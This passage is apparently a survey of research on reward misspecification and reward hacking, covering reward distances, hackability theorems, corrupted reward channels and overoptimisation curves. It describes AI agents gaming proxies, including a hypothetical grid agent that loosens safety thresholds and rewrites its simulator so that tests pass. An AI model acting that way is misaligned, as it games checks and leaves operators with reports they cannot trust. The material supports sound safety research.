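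The standard form also uses reward values for steps that can't occur, such as jumping straight from the dock to the desk. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps, because they are so unlike the training data. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's transition probabilities.

### How STARC makes the bound tight

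STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to fix any policy π, calculate its value V(s) from each state, and replace the reward by

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s).

The advantage of action a under policy π is the amount gained by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Dividing each reward function's advantages by their length gives a standardised reward, and the difference between two reward functions is the distance between their standardised rewards.

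In the robot example, let π be the policy of waiting forever. The only non-zero entry is the one for leaving the dock, which is 8 for the original reward, 8 for the reshaped reward and −1 for the reward function that gives more for waiting. Dividing each by its length gives 1, 1 and −1. We define the distance between two rewards as half the straight-line distance between these normalised values, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The original and reshaped rewards are then at distance 0, although they differed by 100, while the original and the one that gives more for waiting are at distance 1, although they differed by only 0.9.

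Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every distance in the family. The upper bound applies when the proxy rates one policy at least as highly as another. Switching to the policy the proxy rates at least as highly then loses at most U × range × distance in intended reward, where U is a constant for the environment. This holds for any such pair, so it also applies to an agent whose training stops short of the best proxy policy.

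The lower bound states that some such move loses at least L × range × distance, where L is another positive constant. A large distance therefore always means a large worst-case loss relative to the range. The proof uses the solid formed by the occupancy measures, on which each reward defines a direction of increasing value. A small ball fits inside this solid, and two opposite points on the ball have equal value under the proxy. If the angle between the two rewards' directions is at most 90 degrees, the intended values of these points differ in proportion to the sine of that angle. Because both bounds hold, any other distance with an upper and a lower bound of this form must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

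EPIC has neither bound when regret is measured relative to the range. Suppose two reward functions give the robot opposite preferences, but both assign a reward of a million to an impossible jump from dock to desk. If the coverage distribution includes that jump, the correlation is close to 1 and the EPIC distance is close to 0, although the best policy under one reward function is the worst under the other. EPIC's own bound still holds, but only because the million also makes ‖R‖, and therefore the bound, very large.

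EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that always order policies identically. This happens when one function gives 1 or 0.1 depending on the outcome of a particular action, the other swaps these amounts, and both give zero everywhere else. In any environment, the action's average reward under one function is a positive multiple of its average under the other, so the policy ordering is the same.

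Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment at once. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, and reward depends only on the state, all policies earn the same reward. STARC avoids this problem by defining the distance for one environment.

Dividing by the range is a choice. If waiting earns 1.79 under one reward and 1.81 under another, STARC puts them at the maximum distance because the robot's only decision should go differently under each, even though the wrong decision loses just 0.1. Designers whose reward is in meaningful units, such as money, may reasonably care more about the size of that loss than about the STARC distance. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and prove that U and L exist without showing that they are close to 1.

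### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They measured how closely each distance correlated with regret, considering only the best policy for each reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Measuring length with sums of absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The measure of length mattered even more for EPIC, whose standard form gave a correlation of only 0.052 when length was measured another way. Random rewards in small random environments may not resemble the errors designers make, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact figures.

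In a second experiment, the researchers used samples to estimate STARC distances from the true reward for a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, though its real distance is zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is correct, which is enough for choosing between candidate rewards. But sampling noise made an equivalent reward look far away, so such an estimate can't show that a reward is close enough to the true one to guarantee low regret.

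Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data, added a deliberately flawed one called Mirage, and trained new agents on each. The table shows the average true return over nine training runs, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random policy's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
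|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a low distance predicted a good return in both mazes. Testing a policy would have been less reliable. The adversarial method trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. A developer who looked only at those scores would have approved two rewards that new agents could not learn from.

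Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy seldom gets there, so Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards on that policy's data. On an expert's data, its distance from the true reward was just 0.00005. Only the mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the problem. A distance that ignores shaping and scale therefore still needs data that covers the states where the rewards differ.

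### Why equivalence can fail in a new environment

The proof for potential shaping never uses the transition probabilities, so shaped and rescaled rewards remain equivalent to the original however those probabilities change. The equivalence does depend on the discount. If γ rises to 0.99 in the robot example, waiting is worth 100 under the original reward and delivering is worth 19.8, so the robot should wait. Under the reshaped reward, which was built for γ = 0.9, waiting is worth −400 and delivering is worth −39.2, so it should deliver.

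Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes leaves behaviour unchanged only for particular transition probabilities. Suppose a robot can take the stairs for a certain reward of 0.4, or take a lift that is equally likely to stop at floor 1 or floor 2. One reward function gives 1 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2, and another does the reverse. The lift's expected reward is 0.5 under both, so the robot takes the lift. After a repair, the lift stops at floor 1 nine times out of ten. Its expected reward is now 0.9 under the first function and 0.1 under the second, so a robot trained on the second takes the stairs.

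Rewards that share only their best policy are even more fragile. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the state the user likes least. In another example, two rewards for a small grid have the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one reward takes a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4, and the best route under the other doesn't. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that watching the agents on the non-slippery grid would not reveal.

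Skalse and colleagues don't consider STARC's dependence on the environment a serious limitation, because one can recompute the distance with the new environment's transition probabilities. That requires knowing the new environment, or at least being able to sample from it, before relying on the agent there. EPIC can include steps that are impossible during training but may become possible later, although a learned reward is least likely to be accurate on those steps.

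## When an approximate reward gives no guarantee

A proxy that ranks every policy as the intended reward does is safe to optimise, but designers can rarely write one. They might instead accept a proxy that misses some distinctions between policies, as long as no change in policy that raises the proxy lowers the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this weaker property is almost as demanding as a perfect ranking. Other researchers have found conditions under which optimising a flawed reward leads to a large loss whatever the training algorithm. It is hard to judge how well the assumptions behind all these results describe real training.

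### Proxies that never point the wrong way

A proxy reward and the intended reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy value while lowering the intended value. Otherwise they are unhackable. A proxy that ranks all policies correctly is unhackable, and so is a constant reward, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial because it gives the agent nothing to learn. They ask whether any other proxy is unhackable.

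A simple example seems to show that an approximate reward can be unhackable. Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms and gives up at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot can raise its score by abandoning both other rooms to clean the attic, which leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

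Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable, depending on the true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The unhackable cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can instead choose at random, and the proxy is again the one that ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the intended reward. One that cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the intended reward by 0.5, which makes the pair hackable.

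Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically. Containing an open set means that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition.

A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure, so each non-trivial reward has one direction of steepest increase within the solid that the occupancy measures form. From a point inside the solid, small policy changes can move the occupancy measure in any direction within it. Let g and ĝ be unit vectors in the directions of steepest increase for the intended reward and the proxy, with an angle θ between them. Moving along ĝ − g changes the proxy value in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the intended value in proportion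 to cos θ − 1, so the proxy value rises and the intended value falls unless θ is zero. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank policies identically, so no policy change can raise one value while lowering the other.

The theorem also applies if we consider only policies whose proxy value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set. Designers might restrict the policies in this way because they don't mind harmful exchanges among policies that a good training algorithm would never produce.

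The theorem sets no minimum on the size of the loss. If θ is one degree, moving at right angles to the proxy's direction reduces the intended reward by at most 1.7% of what an equally long move directly against the intended reward would. Such a proxy is hackable but nearly harmless, which is why the theorem can rule out a guarantee of no loss without conflicting with the guarantees for small errors.

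Training on a hackable proxy won't necessarily find a behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two possible policies in the opposite order from the intended reward. A dishwashing robot's proxy is therefore hackable if some possible behaviour would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no one expects the robot to find it. They worry more about simple behaviours that score low on the proxy and high on the intended reward, because these can appear early in training and lead designers to trust the proxy before further training moves the agent away from them. The paper suggests refining the definition by counting only losses above some threshold, or by weighting pairs of policies by how likely training is to encounter them.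 It also concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The claim about safety goes beyond the paper's theorem, because it needs an assumption about which policies optimisation finds.

In some environments, the best policy for the proxy is the harmful one, even though the error looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a terminal goal, which carries a large reward, and an instrumental goal, which is only a means to an end. After pursuing the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose, for illustration, that the terminal goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can reach it once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly adds a reward of 5 for each step at the instrumental goal, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there and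 gets none of the intended reward. The error is only 5% of the largest reward, but it is five times the best policy's average reward per step, so the general bound of 2e per step doesn't rule out losing all the intended reward.

### The exception for finite sets of policies

If the set of policies is finite, a proxy reward can rank them imperfectly without being useless. Suppose a proxy starts out equal to the intended reward, and its direction is rotated gradually towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its order reverses, so at the first tie the proxy no longer distinguishes between some policies that the intended reward ranks differently, but it has not reversed the order of any pair.

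Skalse and colleagues originally stated that such a proxy exists for any finite set with at least two different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. It treats the slip as minor, since designers can easily exclude this case. With exactly two policies, for example, no such proxy exists if one policy scores higher under the intended reward. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the intended reward, one that scores them equally is trivial, and one that reverses the ranking is hackable. The same is true for any number of policies whose occupancy measures lie on one line, because rotating the reward makes all of them tie at once.

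Computers store network weights with finite precision, so a network can technically represent only finitely many policies. This helps little in practice, because the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists. The designers' own proxy may not be one, and the proof constructs the unhackable proxy from the intended reward. The exception for finite sets of policies is more useful when developers choose from a short list, such as ten saved versions of a model.

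*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition "particularly strict" and proves a guarantee for only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for a repaired proxy. If the new policy scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it is no worse on the intended reward. Developers need this comparison when deciding whether to replace the reference policy, but the guarantee doesn't cover intermediate policies from training.

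An agent that plans with a learned simulator faces a similar problem, since the better of two policies in the simulator can be the worse one in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Because a policy's value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, the proof relies on finding a small change to the policy that raises its value in one environment and lowers it in the other. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set of policies don't guarantee a safe simulator, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

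### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy reward is certain to do harm. In the paper's model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the state of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.

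The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Two attributes are enough to show the problem, so let x be revenue and y diversity, both at least zero. The proxy is x alone, and the system starts at x = 2.8.

| Revenue x (the proxy) | Diversity y | Utility x + y |
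|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Optimising the proxy at first raises utility, which peaks at about 14.1, when both attributes are about 7.1, and then falls below its starting value. The system stops only when diversity reaches zero, because until then it can always give up some diversity for more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows more generally that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there.

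How bad this is depends on how low the attributes can go. In the table, the owner ends up 2.4 below the start. Suppose instead that the attributes can go below zero, must add up to at most 10, and are each worth 1 − 2^(−s) at level s, so a unit matters more the lower the level is. The utility is 1.94 at (5, 5), 1.00 at (10, 0), −30 at (15, −5) and −1,022 at (20, −10).

The main theorem covers cases like this, in which any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. In these cases, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy pushes utility below any given level. But if every unit of x is worth exactly as much as the unit of y it replaces, the agent can trade y for x forever without doing harm. Omitting an attribute is therefore dangerous when the exchange rate keeps getting worse.

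The model also assumes that lowering one attribute always leaves room to raise another. This holds for advertising slots that compete for space on a page, but not for a recommender whose revenue depends on users staying, since they may leave if the content becomes monotonous. Optimizing the proxy then preserves some of the attributes it omits, such as variety, at least for as long as revenue depends on users staying.

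Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies, which also require that utility have no increasing returns and resource costs have no economies of scale. One is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is the person's utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed for it.

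Another approach is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the agent might destroy a great deal of an attribute omitted from the proxy for a tiny gain, since the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. The approach therefore assumes an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy. The person should then choose the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the table's first row, revenue yields more than three times as much as diversity, so revenue is the right proxy. At 7.1, the two yields are equal and the person should stop the agent. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

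Combining the two ideas gives the strongest result. At each interval, the proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest yields, and the agent holds the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. The person never has to write down a complete utility function, but does need to know which attributes matter most at the moment, including ones that are hard to measure, such as community well-being.

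### When the agent cannot trust the reward it sees

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a smarter agent could notice that its reward is wrong and allow for that. The agent's goal is to maximise the intended reward, but it receives only an observed reward, which may differ from the intended one in some states. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

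If any intended reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee doing well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one possible world, cakes are worth 1 and the shower 0, and in another these values are swapped. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If it divides its time equally between the two activities, it loses half of the available reward in each world. Any other division loses more than half in one of them. Everitt and colleagues extend this argument to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

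"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes the lack of a guarantee as unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, the observed reward carries no information about the intended one. The paper therefore assumes that only a few states have corrupt rewards. It doesn't assume that the error is small everywhere, because all its examples include large errors. It also assumes an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common.

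A second theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* shows that some sets of environments meet all of these assumptions, with at most two corrupt states in each, and still cause nearly the worst possible average regret. This happens both to an agent that maximises the observed reward and to one that accounts for possible corruption and tries to infer the intended reward. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising. But another environment in the set produces exactly the same observed rewards, and in it that state is the worst.

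The underlying problem is that the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't check a false reading against anything else. The remedy is data about states from other sources, and the paper discusses three: the actions of a supervisor who knows the intended reward, stories that convey what people value, and occasional careful evaluations by a person. For instance, the robot could learn from a supervisor in the hallway that people don't spend all day in the shower.

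If five separate sources report on the shower and at most two are corrupt, at least three reports are correct, so the majority is right. More sources help only if their errors are limited in this way, since five sensors with the same fault are no better than one. Richer data can also mislead, for example if the agent misreads what a supervisor's action implies. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and careful evaluations safer than the supervisor's actions.

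### Telling a loss from a disaster

In the worst case, the robot with the corrupted sensor may only bake cakes nobody wants. Its regret is then as large as possible, but the household has lost only some flour compared with not having the robot. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, so it doesn't distinguish a missed opportunity from damage.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's performance against two other values. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so the definition needs a way to distinguish minor harm from catastrophe. For this it uses the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as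 a random arrangement of the world at every step. The paper uses the simplest such course, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

They then call performance η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

performance ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

A value of η near 0 corresponds to the broken vase. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present world better for people than an arbitrary one. The reference is an arbitrary world rather than the worst possible outcome because a capable, malicious agent would aim for the worst outcome, whereas the paper is concerned with an agent that causes harm as a by-product of some other goal.

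In the worked example, the state of the world is a position on a 48 by 48 grid, where one position is the most desirable and another the least. People have already moved the state close to the most desirable one and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from further human progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 8 is beneficial even if a better agent could achieve more, one that achieves 7 is about 0.1-catastrophic, and one that achieves 0 is fully catastrophic.

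The scale depends on which unrelated outcome is the simplest. In the recommender example, utility is 12.4 without the agent and 10 after full optimisation. If this reference outcome is a random feasible point, its average utility is about 8.5, and the agent has undone 61% of the difference between 12.4 and 8.5. If the reference is zero for both attributes, the agent has undone 19% of the corresponding difference. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the choice of reference matters less in complex worlds. In the game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, no very short program is likely to describe a city that anyone would want, so every simple reference is about equally bad.

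### How much a safe reward has to convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much information about the intended reward a proxy must carry to avoid catastrophe. In the paper's model, the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designers fix the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy.

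They use close variants of the two reference values. The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about either the environment or the intended reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best that a fully informed agent can achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. Such an agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so they expect this value to be much lower. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between these two values.

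To reach T, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · D(T, v) bits

of information about the intended reward. Here v is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation, and D(T, v) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability v. The attainability p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring that particular outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face.

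D(T, v) grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy has to guide the agent sensibly in about a million different situations, because the agent could be in any of them.

With T = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D(T, v) is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not absurd number. If p is one in a trillion, the proxy needs at least 290 gigabytes or so. The information can come from any source, so a reward model built on a network trained on a great deal of human writing doesn't have to get all of it from comparisons.

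Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, but these depend on an assumption about what people value. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, where one outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one such record might take terabytes, and they suggest multiplying this by millions or billions of contingencies. By their own analysis, however, D(T, v) depends on how rare acceptable records are, not on their length. If one record in a trillion were acceptable, D(T, v) would be about 19 bits for T = 0.5. It would reach terabytes only if acceptable records were almost unimaginably rare, which is possible if an enormous number of details all have to be right.

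The theorem also assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. The paper acknowledges this limitation and extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same reward. The result then depends on whether the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that this extension hardly helps, but it assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which seems too strong for the energy grid. No operator could reproduce one exact record of a year's operation, but many could get through a year without a major blackout. If a capable agent can almost always reach some group of good outcomes, p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to a few bits.

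However, a small bound doesn't make a proxy safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum. A proxy can carry plenty of information and still miss the flaw that the agent exploits. In the paper's example, the grid operator rewards its agent for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The operator could easily forbid either change once it had thought of it, but it can't list every possibility in advance.

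### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy, combined with some penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

With a strong enough penalty, the agent shifts probability only slightly towards the default policies that score higher on the proxy. To a first approximation, the change in intended value is proportional to the covariance between proxy and intended values across the default policies. A proxy therefore gives some improvement if this covariance is positive on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which may be tiny, or a way for designers to find the right penalty without knowing the intended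 reward.

The paper's abstract applies its results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but its conclusion is more cautious. Developers typically stop training early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen. The paper acknowledges that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based reward while in use, and leaves open whether it might behave as if it were. Training also often rewards behaviour directly, as when people rate a reply for its tone and never see its consequences. The theorem assumes an agent that fully knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy, which training doesn't guarantee.

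Assuming that the reward stays fixed is also pessimistic when developers keep monitoring the system. If the grid operator sees its agent loosening a safety threshold, it can change the reward, so it has to describe only the failures the agent actually finds. This works as long as the operator notices each failure in time and the early ones cause minor damage rather than a blackout.

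## How the strength of optimisation changes the outcome

In the content recommender, trading diversity for revenue first raised utility and then pushed it below its starting value. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy that helps when an agent optimises it lightly can therefore become harmful when the agent optimises it harder. Designers' two main defences are stopping training early and keeping the agent close to a reference policy whose behaviour they already know.

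### Why the intended reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid. Training usually starts inside it and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The intended reward rises too if this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the intended reward fastest. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, for instance because the share of time spent on some action has fallen to zero. It then follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the intended reward's, the intended reward starts to fall.

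Suppose a warehouse robot divides its time between sorting, packing and idling. The intended rewards are 8, 10 and 0, but the proxy swaps the rewards for sorting and packing.

| Point in training | Sorting | Packing | Idling | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Idle time runs out | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.11 | 8.89 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 8.00 |

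Idling is the worst option under both rewards, so reducing it raises both. Once no idle time is left, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing packing with sorting. This lowers the intended value, although it stays above its starting point. Training with a gradually weakening entropy bonus gives a smoother curve of the same shape, which peaks at about 8.5.

The angle between these two rewards is about 22 degrees. If sorting and packing were really worth 9 each, the angle would be 11 degrees and the second stage of training would do no harm.

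Harm becomes more likely as training goes on. In the first stage the proxy rises by 7.5 per unit of distance travelled through the solid, and in the second by only 1.4. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate keeps falling whenever training follows the steepest path. When the rate is low, the policy is moving almost at right angles to the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, so a small error in the reward is enough to make the move harmful.

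### When to stop

This account leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is at most θ. In the example, the second stage runs at 79 degrees to the proxy's direction, so the intended reward could be as much as 79 + θ degrees away from it. If that is more than 90, the second stage might do harm. An equivalent test is to stop as soon as

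proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward),

where the length leaves out any part of the reward that no policy can affect. With θ = 22 degrees, the right-hand side is 2.8. The second stage gains only 1.4, so training stops when the idle time runs out.

Up to that point, no reward within an angle θ of the proxy has fallen, but the next stage of training would lower at least one. If the rate of proxy gain keeps falling, stopping there also gives the best worst-case result across these rewards of any point on the training path. The rule doesn't require a good starting policy, but θ must be correct. If the real angle is larger than the designers think, the agent may do as badly as one trained without early stopping.

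The rule can also stop training that would have helped. If the robot's proxy had been exactly right, stopping when the idle time ran out would have given up 0.89 of an available improvement of 4.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transitions. For each one they drew two random rewards, used the first as the intended reward, and made ten proxies by moving step by step towards the second. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle between the proxy and the intended reward was small. The 19.3% depends heavily on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a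 designer's proxy will turn harmful. The loss from early stopping is more informative, because it occurred even though the rule was given the correct angle, which designers would have to estimate.

### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

More training is only one way to optimise harder. In their 2022 experiments with nine proxies, Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

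Of the five proxies that lowered the intended reward, four did so abruptly at a particular network size. When the proxy was average speed, larger networks blocked the on-ramp, while small ones slowed the other traffic slightly to let the car merge. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but did political damage that the proxy left out. The fifth case, insulin dosing, had no sudden drop. Its intended reward measured the expected cost to a patient with little money, and larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive.

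More capable agents sometimes did better on the intended reward. In the Atari game, the intended reward was the game score, but the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived longer and scored more.

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was a weak warning sign. Pan and colleagues measured it for agents less than 1% of the way through training and for the agents with the highest proxy reward. It was lower in the second group but usually still high, and only one of the traffic proxies had a negative correlation.

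They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Three detectors tested on five tasks scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

These networks were small, and four simulations can't show how common such thresholds are. Laidlaw and colleagues later found reward hacking in five settings, three of them adapted from these simulations, which at least confirms that such proxies can be exploited.

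### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Among language models, the intended reward has tended to fall along a smooth curve. To measure this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They called this model's score the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

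They then optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

best-of-n: x · (α − βx)

reinforcement learning: x · (α − β log x),

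where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at x = α / (2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at x = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance.

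Policy size had little effect. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This result differs from the thresholds in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but it comes from only two model sizes. The comparison is also limited because Pan and colleagues' agents learned from scratch, so a small network might never find the harmful policy, whereas both language models could already write fluent answers.

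Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh judgements and training a new reward model at regular intervals. Over k rounds that each cover a distance of x/k, the total gain is x · (α − β log x + β log k). This is βx · log k more than a single round would give, assuming the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up.

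The gold reward was itself a neural network, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between people's judgements and what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to stop holding for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a human-written one, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits this rate too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

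### Why a KL limit can fail

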